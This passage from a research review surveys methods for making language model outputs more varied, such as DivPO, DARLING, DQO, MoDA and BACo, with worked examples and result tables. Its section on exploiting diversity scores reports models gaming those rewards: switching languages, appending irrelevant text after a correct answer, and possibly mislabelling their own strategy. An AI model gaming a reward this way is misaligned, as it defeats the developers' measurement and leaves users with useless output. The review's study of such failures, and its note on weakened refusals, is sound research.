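In one test, the researchers made 10,000 requests to Llama 3.1 8B for a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation. Before diversity training, the model chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. The table shows the number of different values each model gave as a share of its valid answers, averaged over the three attributes.

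| Model | Distinct values |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% |
| Llama after DPO | 8.5% |
| Llama after DivPO | 54.1% |

The paper reports this as 45.6% more diversity than DPO, but the difference is 45.6 percentage points, and DivPO produced more than six times as many distinct values. The researchers trained and tested on the same single prompt, so the result shows that training can spread a model's answers to one prompt more evenly, but not that the model will vary its answers to other requests.

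In a second test, the model listed five words for a story with a given title, using 5,000 titles for training and 1,000 others for testing. With ρ at 30%, DivPO's lists contained 74.6% more distinct words than DPO's, and their reward was 6.4% lower. For the title "The Eyes of the World", 11 of DPO's 16 lists included "witness". When Llama turned the lists into one-paragraph stories, those from DivPO's lists had only 15% more distinct words than those from DPO's. These diversity scores count words, so they don't measure differences in plot.

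### Crediting answers that mean something different

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, measure diversity by comparing the meaning of answers. Their method, DARLING, draws eight answers per prompt, and a reward model scores the quality of each. A classifier trained on human judgements then predicts whether the two answers in each pair mean the same thing. An answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that differ from it, and its final reward is its quality score multiplied by its diversity.

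Suppose a model writes four jokes about programming, and two of them rely on the double meaning of "bug". Each bug joke differs from two of the three others, so its diversity is 2/3, while the other two jokes have a diversity of 1. If all four have a quality of 0.9 and the reward is quality times diversity, the bug jokes get 0.6 and the others 0.9. GRPO compares these rewards with their average of 0.75, so it makes the bug jokes less probable and the others more probable. If all four jokes were the same, every reward would be 0 and GRPO would not favor any of them. This kind of reward can make a rare answer more probable only if that answer is in the sampled group.

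The researchers trained two Llama models on 10,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations. The table shows the number of functionally different answers out of ten on *NoveltyBench*, and how often GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the model's answers to a reference on general requests.

| Model | Training | Different answers | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| | GRPO | 2.08 | 48.7% |
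| | DivPO | 4.34 | 43.5% |
| | DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 2.95 | 44.6% |
| | GRPO | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| | DARLING | 4.26 | 80.4% |

The gain in variety over GRPO is large, but the test is close to the training target, since DARLING's classifier learned from the same human labels as the one that scores *NoveltyBench*. Some of DARLING's gain in quality comes from leaving out a step in GRPO, which normally divides each answer's advantage by the spread of rewards in its group. That step magnifies meaningless differences when all the answers are about equally good. When the researchers also left it out of plain GRPO, the 8B model's win rate rose to 52.6%, which cut DARLING's lead from 6.4 points to 2.6. The number of different answers rose only to 2.28, so the diversity reward accounts for nearly all the extra variety but less than half of the extra quality.

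Rewarding varied answers improved accuracy on competition mathematics. Li and colleagues trained a separate classifier to recognise equivalent solutions and applied the method to Qwen3 base models with 4 and 14 billion weights. Averaged over four competitions, accuracy on a single attempt was 3.5 and 1.9 percentage points higher than with GRPO, respectively, and the chance that at least one of 128 attempts was right was 7.6 and 10.2 points higher. The gains were largest on the hardest competition. The method probably helps because reinforcement learning can only strengthen solutions the model attempts, so a model that keeps trying different approaches finds more that work.

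### Measuring the spread of a whole group

Answers that fall into a few tight clusters can still have a high average distance between them, as Mironov and Prokhorenkova's square showed. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues saw this when they trained a model to recommend a city (*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, 2025). With a quality reward alone, the model kept recommending the same city. When they added the average distance between answers to the reward, two cities dominated 100 recommendations.

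Their method, diversity quality optimisation (DQO), uses a determinant instead. It treats each answer's embedding as an arrow of length 1 and computes the squared volume of the shape that the arrows span. For two answers with similarity s, the squared volume is 1 − s², so it is 1 for unrelated answers and 0 for identical ones. With more answers, a single exact repeat makes the volume 0, however much the others differ. In the city test, this reward produced the widest range of recommendations.

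The reward uses the logarithm of the volume, which would be minus infinity for a group containing a repeat. Chen and colleagues therefore add 1 to each diagonal entry of the similarity matrix L, which amounts to adding the identity matrix I. Each answer then gets credit for how much it adds to the group:

credit = log [det(L + I) for the whole group / det(L + I) without this answer]

Suppose three of four answers are identical and the fourth is unrelated. The determinant for the whole group is 8. Removing one of the copies lowers it to 6, and removing the unrelated answer lowers it to 4. Each copy therefore gets a credit of log(8/6), or 0.29, and the unrelated answer gets log(8/4), or 0.69. *Forty Shades of Blue* describes DQO as giving the whole group the same reward, but this leave-one-out credit is higher for the unrelated answer than for the copies.

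DQO multiplies the credit for varied answers by a weight α and adds it to the quality reward. On general instructions with α at 1, the average reward for one answer was 5.92, against 5.65 for ordinary reinforcement learning, and the best of ten answers scored 8.74 against 8.39. Raising α to 2 made the wording more varied still but lowered the score for one answer to 5.42. On GSM8K, DQO was about as accurate as GRPO in a single try (76.3% against 76.8%) and solved more problems within ten tries (91.2% against 87.9%).

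### Sums, products and quality gates

DQO adds quality and difference, and DARLING multiplies them. Both can favour a bad answer over a good one. Suppose three answers to a prompt have these scores:

| Answer | Quality | Difference | Sum | Product | Sum with a gate at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good and common | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.09 | 1.0 |
| Good and different | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.48 | 1.4 |
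| Poor and unusual | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.18 | 0.2 |

All three rules rank the good, different answer first, but the sum and the product both rank the poor, unusual answer above the good, common one. A quality gate reverses that order by counting difference only for answers above a quality threshold, here 0.5, so the poor answer scores only its quality of 0.2.

The gate also changes whether GRPO makes the good, common answer more or less probable. Under the sum, the average reward is 1.17, so this answer's reward is below average and training makes the answer less probable. With the gate, the average is 0.87, and the answer becomes more probable.

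In experiments, it mattered little whether the quality and variety scores were added or multiplied. When Li and colleagues rescaled the scores and added them, the 8B model gave 5.23 different answers with a win rate of 53.2%, close to the product's 5.49 and 55.2%. In mathematics, a wrong solution has a quality of 0, so under the product it earns nothing however unusual it is. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to a model that rewrites training solutions. A rewrite earns credit for variety only if its final answer is right and another model accepts its reasoning.

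The gate's threshold has to be set at the lowest quality that is acceptable. An answer with a quality of 0.55 and a difference of 0.9 passes the gate above and earns 1.45, more than the good and different answer. With a gate, the reward model only has to separate acceptable answers from poor ones, which helps because Jiang and colleagues found that reward models are least reliable at ranking answers of similar quality.

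### Rewarding different genres, tones and names

In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) reward variety in four features a reader would notice: genre, style, tone and names. An embedding would instead reduce every difference between two stories to one distance. Their method, DivLM, first trains a base model on 18 million tokens of fiction, then adds back 60% of the weight changes that had turned the base model into an assistant. Reinforcement learning then starts from this more varied model.

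During reinforcement learning, the model writes ten stories per prompt, and a language model labels each with one of nine genres, three styles and three tones. The reward is highest when the labels are evenly spread. Ten stories divide most evenly into tones as four, three and three. If seven are sombre, two neutral and one humorous, each sombre story scores 0.5, each neutral one 0.83 and the humorous one 0.67. The humorous story scores less than the neutral ones, even though its tone is rarer, because its count is further from an even share.

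Names have no fixed list of categories, so they get a different score:

name score = (1 − the average share of the other stories that contain each name)^5

A story scores 0.55 if each of its names appears in one of the nine other stories, and 0.05 if each appears in four of them. A cap prevents the model from offsetting a repeated name by adding dozens of invented ones.

The quality gate uses three yes-or-no checks: whether the story follows the prompt, contains no comments about itself, and is complete. A story that passes at least two earns credit for variety. Malformed text scores −1, and a length penalty discourages short stories.

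With Llama 3.1 8B, ten stories for the same prompt covered 1.9 of the nine genres on average before training and 3.4 after. The number of tones rose from 1.8 to 2.5 out of three, and the share of complete stories rose from 73% to 98.5%. Gemma 2 9B gained less, with genres rising from 2.0 to 2.8, possibly because the researchers had tuned the settings only for Llama.

To test whether the story features mattered, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos trained another version with embedding distance as the diversity reward. It reached nearly the same average distance as DivLM (0.230 against 0.226), but covered no more styles than the original model and barely more tones. Two sets of stories can therefore have a similar spread of embeddings but differ greatly in the range of styles and tones they cover.

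Three people also rated sets of five stories for 30 prompts on a scale from 1 to 5. DivLM's sets scored 3.87 for diversity and DQO's scored 2.82, while their quality scores were almost equal (4.02 and 4.01). The raters did not see the original model's stories, so their scores don't measure how much DivLM improved on it.

### Numbered roles in one model

A model that always varies its answers can be unhelpful when someone wants one reliable reply. *Forty Shades of Blue* avoids this by letting users switch variety on. Its method, mode-conditioned diversity alignment (MoDA), trains one set of weights to answer under six numbered roles.

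1. The software sends the same request to the model six times, with a different system prompt each time, from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6". The numbers have no built-in meaning, so training determines how the roles differ. (Described personas are a separate approach, covered later.)
2. An embedding model locates each final answer, leaving out any reasoning before it. The answer's diversity score is half the cosine distance to the nearest of the other five, so two roles that give the same answer both score 0.
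3. A reward model rates the answer. The software compares the rating with a threshold that it has worked out for that prompt in advance.
4. Answers at or above the threshold earn credit for diversity. All answers also get a quality reward, which is positive above the threshold, negative below it and levels off in both directions.
5. The software subtracts penalties for answers that run past 512 tokens, switch language or mention the role.
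6. GRPO compares the six rewards and updates the shared weights, with a KL penalty to keep the model near its original version.

The threshold comes from the original model. Before training begins, that model answers each prompt five times, and the reward model rates the answers. Then:

threshold = lowest rating + α × (highest rating − average rating)

If the five ratings are 10, 12, 13, 14 and 16, and α is 0.5, the average is 13 and the threshold is 10 + 0.5 × 3 = 11.5. This is below the original model's average, so the gate excludes clearly poor answers without requiring excellent ones. Each prompt needs its own threshold because reward models rate answers to some prompts higher than others.

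The total reward is:

quality reward + 100 × gate × diversity score − penalties

Here the gate is 1 for answers that pass and 0 for the rest. With so much weight on diversity, the gate probably does more than the quality reward to keep the answers good.

In standard mode, the user prompts the trained model without a role and gets a single ordinary answer. In diverse mode, the software asks the same question under several roles and can show the user all the answers, rank them with a quality model, or have another model combine them. Before training, Qwen3-8B named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times it was asked for one well-received book. After training, the six roles named six different books, though four of the titles contain "night".

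In the main test, the researchers turned reasoning off and compared methods on open-ended questions held out of the training data. They measured semantic diversity as the mean pairwise distance and general capability as the average accuracy on seven standard tests.

| Model | Semantic diversity | Vendi score | General capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.132 | 1.83 | 62.9% |
| With DARLING (better of two versions) | 0.203 | 2.33 | 57.9% |
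| With DivPO | 0.274 | 2.86 | 66.2% |
| With MoDA | 0.482 | 4.40 | 73.2% |

MoDA also named 40 distinct shades of blue in 100 tries, compared with 18 for the original model.

Most of the rise in general capability came from TruthfulQA, where accuracy went from 22% to 58%, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, where it went from 48% to 73%. On school mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions, accuracy changed by about two points or less. With reasoning turned on, the average rose only from 75.8% to 76.8%, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 90.3% to 83.9%.

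The capability scores also come from standard mode, so they do not measure the quality of the varied answers. Other tests do, with mixed results. On *NoveltyBench*, quality rose from 4.58 to 5.47. On a test of proposing hypotheses from data, diversity rose from 0.144 to 0.547 while quality fell from 4.03 to 3.80. On a test of proposing future research papers, MoDA's answers were less varied than DivPO's and equal in quality.

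With reasoning on, semantic diversity rose from 0.136 to 0.909 and quality on *NoveltyBench* fell from 4.90 to 3.39. A distance of 0.909 means a similarity of about 0.09, which is as low as Jiang and colleagues found between answers to unrelated prompts. This suggests that many of the answers were no longer about the question, though the two studies may have used different embedding models.

### How models exploit diversity scores

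Reward hacking means raising a score without improving what the score is meant to measure. Diversity scores are easy to hack because most ways of making answers different don't make them more useful.

Rewards based on wording are easy to exploit. Li and colleagues replaced DARLING's classifier with a count of four-word sequences that appear in no other answer. In mathematics, the model learned to switch languages or add reflections on how hard the problem was. Its average single-try accuracy was 22.5%, below the 23.4% of plain GRPO. On general requests, this reward gave a similar win rate to DARLING but only 3.59 different answers out of ten, compared with DARLING's 5.49.

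Rewards based on meaning are open to hacking too. When Chen and colleagues combined DQO with a simple check for the correct result, the model gave the right answer first and then added irrelevant text to make its responses look different. They switched to a reward model that rates the whole text, which makes the method harder to use where training normally relies on automatic checks. A model can also misreport what it did. *LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers* (2026) rewards a model for using different strategies on optimisation problems, with more credit for rarer ones. The model names its own strategy, so it could earn credit by changing only the label. To prevent this, the software checks the label against the content and excludes any answer that fails.

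*Forty Shades of Blue* tests what happens without a gate. The researchers trained versions of Qwen3-8B with different rewards and measured their accuracy on the seven standard tests, with and without roles.

| Reward | Accuracy, standard mode | Accuracy, diverse mode | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 63.2% | 61.8% | 0.131 |
| Diversity only | 61.1% | 10.7% | 0.993 |
| Sum, diversity weight 1 | 67.4% | 68.0% | 0.204 |
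| Sum, diversity weight 10 | 64.5% | 5.7% | 0.976 |
| Gate, one role | 69.0% | 69.9% | 0.239 |
| Gate, six roles (MoDA) | 73.2% | 71.6% | 0.257 |

With the summed reward, the diversity bonus did no harm in diverse mode at one weight, but a weight ten times larger made the answers useless. With the gated reward, the model stayed accurate at a weight of 100. Accuracy in standard mode never fell below 61%, so someone who tested such a model only with ordinary questions could miss that its varied answers are nonsense.

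This table also weakens the case for using several roles, because a single role with the same reward reached almost the same diversity as six. MoDA's diversity here is 0.257, far below the 0.482 in the main test. The comparison models trained for half as long as the main one, but MoDA's accuracy is identical in both tables, so shorter training does not clearly explain the lower diversity.

A gate works only as well as the quality score it relies on. MoDA's reward model tends to favour long answers. GLM-4-9B, another open model trained with MoDA, learned to open its answers with empty phrases about being a model, and removing those phrases raised its *NoveltyBench* quality from 2.74 to 3.30. It also switched languages so often that the researchers had to raise the penalty sharply.

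Human ratings can reveal when a model has gamed a diversity metric. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos also trained a version of DPO that gives more weight to pairs with distant embeddings. Its stories had the highest embedding distance of the models compared, but only 1.7% were complete. People rated them 1.8 out of 5 for quality and 2.95 for diversity, well below DivLM's diversity rating of 3.87. Readers may be unwilling to rate bad stories as diverse, even when the stories all differ.

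### How far the results extend to larger models

Nearly all this evidence comes from open models with about 1 to 14 billion weights. The main exception is DARLING's test on Llama 3.3 70B. The 70B model gave 44% more different answers after DARLING training than before, while the 8B model stayed about as varied, going from 5.28 to 5.49 different answers out of ten. Springer and colleagues found that larger models tend to lose more variety in post-training, so they may have more to regain. Even so, the 70B model finished at 4.26, below where the 8B model was before DARLING training.

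The 70B result also shows that a small reward model can usefully guide a much larger model, since DARLING's reward model had only 8 billion weights. This may not hold for the strongest current models, because a more capable model may find ways to exploit a reward model that a weaker one would miss, and the diversity score gives it a second target. None of these experiments tested this possibility.

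Settings do not transfer reliably even between small models, as Gemma's smaller gains and GLM's language switching show. Rankings of the methods also change between papers. DivPO made Llama's outputs more varied than the starting model's in its own paper, but less varied in Li and colleagues' comparison. DARLING raised quality in its own tests, but lowered general capability when the MoDA researchers trained with it on their data. DQO barely changed the range of genres when Solati Dehkordi and Lampos applied it to stories. Each method does best in the paper that introduced it, where its developers chose the data, settings and tests.

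## Keeping or restoring the variety of the base model

Some methods aim to match the base model's own spread of answers, whereas a diversity reward makes a model's answers differ from one another. Suppose a base model asked for a café name suggests a pun 60% of the time, a street name 30% and a local legend 10%. A diversity reward pushes a model towards using all three equally often, while a method that matches the base model aims to keep the original proportions, with names as good as a tuned model's.

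Some of the base model's variety consists of poor answers, so recovering all of it would be the wrong goal. In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) drew ten answers per prompt from the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, using open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. The base model gave 8.1 distinct answers with an average quality score of 1.28, and the tuned version gave 2.6 with an average of 7.62.

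### Annotation-anchored training

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model both how to write a good answer and which content to choose. Springer and colleagues separate the two with a formula:

probability of an answer = sum over possible contents z of R(z) × Q(answer, given z)

For a given prompt, R is the probability of choosing a particular content, such as a story set in Baghdad, and Q is the probability of the exact text given that content. Ordinary fine-tuning replaces both R and Q with those of the examples. Annotation-anchored training tries to keep the base model's R and change only Q. If the base model sets 40% of its stories at sea, 35% in cities and 25% in space, the tuned model should do the same, even if 90% of the fine-tuning stories take place at sea.

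For this to work, the choice of content has to appear as text that training can treat separately. The method has three steps:

1. **Pretraining.** Another model reads each document in short chunks and writes a few tags for each one. A passage from a novel might get "TOPIC: family relationships" and "ACTION: departure". The tags go in front of their chunk, and the new model learns to predict both. Since most tags follow earlier text, the model learns which contents are likely in a given context.
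2. **Fine-tuning.** The developers tag each example answer in the same way and put the tags between the prompt and the answer. The model reads the tags, but training adjusts its weights only to predict the answer. It learns to write well for given tags without learning which tags the examples favour.
3. **Use.** The model writes tags first, then an answer that fits them, and the software discards the tags.

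Springer and colleagues pretrained models of three sizes this way and compared them with models that had ordinary pretraining and fine-tuning. The table shows how varied the models' stories were, measured by the entropy of the same eight features the researchers used to test released models.

| Weights | Base model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Annotation-anchored | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
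| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

The paper's headline figure, a sixfold smaller collapse, comes from the last row: ordinary fine-tuning reduced the largest model's entropy by 1.68 points, and the new method reduced it by 0.26. For the middle model, the loss was only 2.3 times smaller. The method also increased variety on three sets of chatbot requests.

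A further experiment tested whether the method shields the model from narrow examples. The researchers fine-tuned the largest model on about 200,000 short stories that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics. With ordinary fine-tuning, more varied examples led to more varied stories from the model. Anchoring made this effect much weaker and almost removed it for the personas in the stories. The remaining effect on topics is understandable, because the same weights produce tags and answers, so training on the answers can still shift the tags.

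The method caused little loss of accuracy. The two kinds of model averaged within 1.4 points of each other on nine tests of knowledge and reasoning at every size, and within one point on GSM8K. The stories still read like the work of very small models. One, tagged "world-building" and "global issues", describes a world where "the cities grew strange, and humans became less relatable to one another".

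The main obstacle is that the method has to begin in pretraining. When the researchers fine-tuned an ordinary 1-billion-weight base model with tags, its stories scored 7.06, less than halfway from ordinary fine-tuning (6.64) to the full method (7.67). Tagging also takes a lot of compute. Labelling the corpus of about 60 billion tokens took three days on a machine with eight GPUs, longer than the two days needed to pretrain the largest model. Developers can reuse the tags for models of any size, but larger models usually learn from more text. At the same rate, tagging Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens would take that machine about 300 days.

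### Changing the objective

Developers who start from an ordinary base model can instead change what the later stages of training optimise. One proposal is to change the direction of the KL penalty, which keeps a tuned model close to its starting model. Suppose the starting model gives two good ideas a probability of 0.5 each, and the tuned model gives them 0.99 and 0.01. Reverse KL, the usual penalty, averages over what the tuned model writes and comes to 0.64. Forward KL averages over what the starting model writes and comes to 1.61. If the tuned model gives the second idea a probability of zero, reverse KL rises only to 0.69, while forward KL becomes infinite. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) note in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that some researchers have replaced reverse KL with other measures for this reason.

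Forward KL protects only the answers in the distribution it is measured from. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) note in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* that ordinary supervised fine-tuning already minimises a forward KL measured from the example answers. Supervised fine-tuning still removed 62% of the semantic diversity of Olmo 3's reasoning variant. A forward KL penalty would have to be measured from the base model's answers to preserve their variety.

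Soft Preference Learning keeps reverse KL but splits it into two parts. One part rewards the model for spreading its probability widely, which is an entropy bonus, and the other penalises answers that the starting model finds improbable. The standard objective gives both the same weight, β. Slocum and colleagues give the entropy bonus its own weight, α, which changes the best possible result to:

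tuned probability ∝ (starting probability)^(β/α) × exp(reward / α)

When α equals β, this is the standard formula. Suppose 80% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and the starting model gives both the same probability. With both weights at 0.1, the tuned model gives A 99.9999% of the time. Raising α to 0.2 lowers A's share only to 99.9%, and raising it to 1 lowers A's share to 80%.

A larger α also flattens the starting model's own probabilities. If α is twice β, three equally rewarded jokes with starting probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% end up at 42%, 32% and 26%. The method can therefore spread answers more evenly than the starting model does, so it does not strictly preserve the original variety.

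In tests with Mistral 7B, the method gave a better balance of diversity and quality on all nine pairs of measures than raising the temperature of a DPO model. On the hardest GSM8K problems, with 128 tries each, it outperformed DPO by 10% and DPO at a higher temperature by 4%. On easy and medium problems, ordinary DPO did best. The best settings lay between the standard objective and α = 1, because quality fell as α grew. Noise in the ratings may explain part of the drop in quality. Raters disagreed on 37% of the pairs in one of the training datasets, probably often by mistake, and a model trained to match the proportions of their choices also reproduces their mistakes.

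GEM, a method from Li and colleagues, changes the objective used in supervised fine-tuning. The standard objective raises the probability of the example's next token and lowers that of every other token indefinitely. Training on "I like coffee" therefore makes "tea" less probable after "I like", though "tea" is just as sensible. In its simplest form, GEM takes probability only from the token the model currently ranks first, and stops once the example's token ranks first. The version used in the experiments also takes probability from other tokens, with relatively more coming from probable tokens and less from rare ones.

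In theory, a model trained with GEM learns the probabilities in its training examples raised to the power 0.7 and rescaled. If 90% of the examples compare time to a river and 10% to a thief, the model would choose the river 82% of the time and the thief 18%. After fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, the entropy of the model's outputs was 0.76 with GEM and 0.42 with the ordinary objective. On HumanEval, GEM raised the share of problems with at least one correct program in 100 tries from 75.5% to 82.5%. The success rate of a single try was almost identical (32.6% against 32.7%), so the extra variety did not come from adding wrong programs. GEM needs about as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning.

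### Training on whole distributions

Another option is to change the training data so that a model learns from many valid answers to one request instead of a single ideal answer. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) uses more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including one person's answers to a survey, poems of a particular form and draws from a random number generator. Each training example describes a task, then lists many outputs in random order, and the model learns to predict only the outputs. Only the description precedes the first output, so the model does best by spreading its probability over everything that fits. With each further output, it can narrow its predictions to match the pattern.

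The researchers started from the base versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B and trained them for one pass through the data. They then asked for 100 answers to each of 22 requests whose answers can be checked. The table shows the number of distinct valid answers, averaged over the three models.

| Prompt | Base model | Chat model | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
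| Three examples only | 37.2 | 21.5 | 42.1 |
| Description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |

Given only a description, Gemma produced 40.5 distinct valid answers after Spectrum Tuning, while neither of its ordinary versions produced more than 6.2. But the method has this large advantage over the base model only when the prompt contains no examples. Someone with a base model who can write three examples gets most of the benefit without any training.

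The resulting model is not a general assistant. On standard tests, it does about as well as its base model and usually worse than the chat version. People also judged its answers to open-ended chat requests. On prompts from *NoveltyBench*, it produced more answers that were both valid and distinct than the other versions of Gemma did. On a second set of prompts, it did no better than the base model given examples. Many of those prompts set precise requirements, such as an answer in five words, which the model often ignored.

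### Putting base-model layers back

Some methods alter or combine finished models instead of changing how they are trained. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each with its own weights. Post-training usually changes these weights but not the model's structure, so individual layers can be swapped between a base model and its tuned version. In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Zhang and colleagues replace a block of neighbouring layers in the tuned model with the corresponding layers from the base model, a method they call Selective Layer Restoration.

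The software chooses which block to replace by testing every possible block on 40 prompts, such as a request for a random whole number from 0 to 5. It reads the probabilities of the first token directly, so it needs no sampling and no judge. For each block, it records how much probability falls on valid answers and how evenly it is spread among them. The search takes between 30 minutes and an hour on one GPU. The chosen block gives the most even spread while keeping at least 90% of the tuned model's validity score. In Llama 3.1 8B, the chosen block was six layers near the middle of the stack.

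The search uses only digits and letters, but the chosen blocks also worked on other tasks. Across poems, stories and jokes from three models of 7 to 9 billion weights, semantic diversity rose by 42.5% on average and judged quality fell by 2.1%. A simpler method, which mixes all the weights of the two models in a fixed proportion, raised diversity by 27.3% and lowered quality by 6.0%. On questions with many correct answers, such as naming a US national park, the share of correct answers that the model gave at least once rose by 169.5%, while precision fell by 1.8%.

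Restoring the same number of layers at the start of the stack changed little, and restoring them at the end could damage the answers. The gains persisted at a higher temperature and with verbalized sampling. Restored models also solved more GSM8K problems at every number of tries, but the test included only problems where the original tuned model's most probable answer was wrong, which favours any altered model. Quality fell most on poems and stories, perhaps because the swap undoes some of what the model had learned about people's preferences.

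### Switching between two models

Wang and colleagues keep both models intact and let them write one answer together. Their method, BACo, switches between the models at word boundaries. At each point, its best-performing version applies these rules:

1. If the tuned model's most probable token is punctuation or formatting, the tuned model supplies it.
2. Otherwise, if the base model's most probable token has a probability below a threshold, the base model supplies the next token.
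3. In all other cases, the tuned model does.

If a user asks for a summer destination, the base model might give no place a probability above 0.1, so the base model would choose the place and the tuned model would write most of the explanation. With a higher threshold, the base model writes more of the text, so a user can adjust the variety without retraining. In practice, the base model contributes most near the beginning of an answer.

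BACo had a reported 21.3% joint improvement in diversity and quality over the strongest other inference-time methods. Four expert annotators judged its sets of answers more diverse than the tuned model's in 79% of comparisons on *NoveltyBench* prompts and 64% on real chatbot requests. They also rated its quality higher on the *NoveltyBench* prompts, at 4.04 out of 5 against 2.83, although a reward model had scored the two almost equally. Such a large quality gain is surprising because BACo adds text from a weaker model, and the comparison would be worth repeating with more raters.

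Two control experiments help explain the gains. Switching at random increased the variety of wording but did poorly on measures of meaning, so the switching rules contribute to the results. Switching between two different tuned models added almost no variety, which suggests that the variety comes from the base model and not from combining two models. The method also increased variety in a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. There, 15% of BACo's answers had a similarity below 0.6, the range the researchers call genuinely diverse, compared with 8% for min-p sampling at the same quality.

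BACo has to keep two models in memory and run both for each token, which roughly doubles the computation. At high thresholds, one of the models sometimes ends the answer too early. The software can detect most of these answers by their length and generate them again.

### Strengthening selected weights

*CreativityNeuro* (Schapiro, Park and colleagues, 2026) needs only the tuned model. It gives the model a few prompts that call for creativity, such as "Surprise me", and a few that do not, such as "Be precise". It roughly measures how much each weight matters for each set of prompts by multiplying the weight's size by the strength of the signals that reach it. It then enlarges the weights that rank near the top for the creative prompts but not for the others. The method needs no training or example answers, but it has no link to the base model's variety.

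The researchers tested CreativityNeuro on six models of 3 to 14 billion weights, using a psychological test that asks for ten words as unrelated as possible. Without it, each model's ten most common words made up 25.5% of its answers on average, and several models often gave "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone". CreativityNeuro cut this share by 10.2 percentage points. The researchers chose the best of several settings for each model using this same test, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere. On tasks with longer answers, the average similarity among a model's answers fell by only 2.4% for unusual uses of objects and 5.5% for game-show challenges.

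In a study with 720 people, the altered models' ideas scored higher for originality and surprise but lower for usefulness. One idea was to hollow out a book's pages to make a giant marimba. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 3.13 points. The researchers tried to prevent this by excluding the weights that mattered most for MMLU questions from the alteration, but accuracy fell by a further 0.71 points. This suggests that the weights involved in unusual associations also carry factual knowledge.

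### What each method needs and what it may lose

| Method | Base weights | Training | Extra computation in use | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotation-anchored training | Must be pretrained with tags | Pretraining and fine-tuning | A few tags per answer | Tagging the whole corpus |
| Soft Preference Learning | Not needed if a fine-tuned model is available | Preference tuning | None | Worse on easier mathematics |
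| GEM | Needed | Fine-tuning | None | None found in single tries |
| Spectrum Tuning | Needed | Fine-tuning | None | Weaker as a general assistant |
| Selective Layer Restoration | Needed | None | None | Slightly lower quality |
| BACo | Needed | None | A second model | Answers that end early |
| CreativityNeuro | Not needed | None | None | Less knowledge, less useful ideas |

Someone with both the base and tuned versions of an open model can try layer restoration in an afternoon. CreativityNeuro is the only option here for someone who has a tuned model but neither its base model nor the means to train. People who use a commercial model through its website can't use any of these methods, because they all require access to the weights or, in BACo's case, to the base model.

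The gains in different papers are not comparable, because one team counts distinct valid answers, another measures embedding distance and a third measures the entropy of story features. Most of the models tested are also small, and larger ones may respond differently.

Post-training also teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so a method that restores the base model's behaviour could weaken those refusals. BACo could plausibly do this, because the base model's influence is greatest at the start of an answer, where a refusal would normally begin. Wang and colleagues warn that greater diversity might amplify harmful outputs, and they recommend using BACo with content filters.

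Annotation-anchored training carries a subtler version of the same risk. Its fine-tuning data included 100,000 examples from two safety datasets. The model can learn from these examples how to word a refusal, but the method deliberately prevents it from learning which tags are typical of them. If it receives a harmful request, it might therefore write tags that describe a helpful reply and then follow them. The accuracy tests on knowledge and mathematics would not reveal this, so a developer would need to compare refusals before and after the change.

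## Persona prompts as a source of different ideas

A persona prompt, such as "You are a retired sailor who lives in a small port," tells a model to answer as a described person. The description becomes part of the text the model continues, so it changes the probabilities of every token in the answer. If asked to name a café, the model may favour names about harbours and tides instead of a pun on "bean".

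The new answers can be as repetitive as the old ones. If "The Anchor" has a probability of .7 under the sailor persona, about seven in ten runs with that persona will return it. Variety therefore comes from many personas whose typical answers differ. If ten personas have ten different favourites, each with a probability of .7, running each persona once would return about seven of those favourites.

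### Differences between sessions and within them

Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, measured these two effects separately. They had GPT-4o suggest ten fitness products, one at a time, in each of 99 sessions. In one condition, the sessions had no persona. In another, each session used the persona of a named fitness entrepreneur, such as the founder of Lululemon. In a third, each used an ordinary persona drawn at random from a large collection, such as "an award-winning ink chemist". Ninety-nine people did the same task.

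GPT-4o then labelled every idea by its area of fitness, the psychological need it serves and the form of the product, giving 810 possible combinations. The table shows how many combinations each group produced in total, how many appeared among the first ideas of ten sessions, and how many new categories each additional idea added within a session.

| Source of ideas | Combinations, all ideas | Combinations, ten first ideas | New categories per idea |
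|---|---|---|---|
| People | 208 | 9.0 | 1.02 |
| No persona | 89 | 6.0 | 1.02 |
| Entrepreneurs | 164 | 8.5 | 0.99 |
| Ordinary personas | 208 | 9.5 | 0.88 |

Ordinary personas matched the people overall, but each session explored less after its first idea, because the persona stays in the text and keeps biasing later ideas towards it. The entrepreneur personas did worse than the ordinary ones, perhaps because texts often mention such entrepreneurs together, so their names lead the model to similar ideas.

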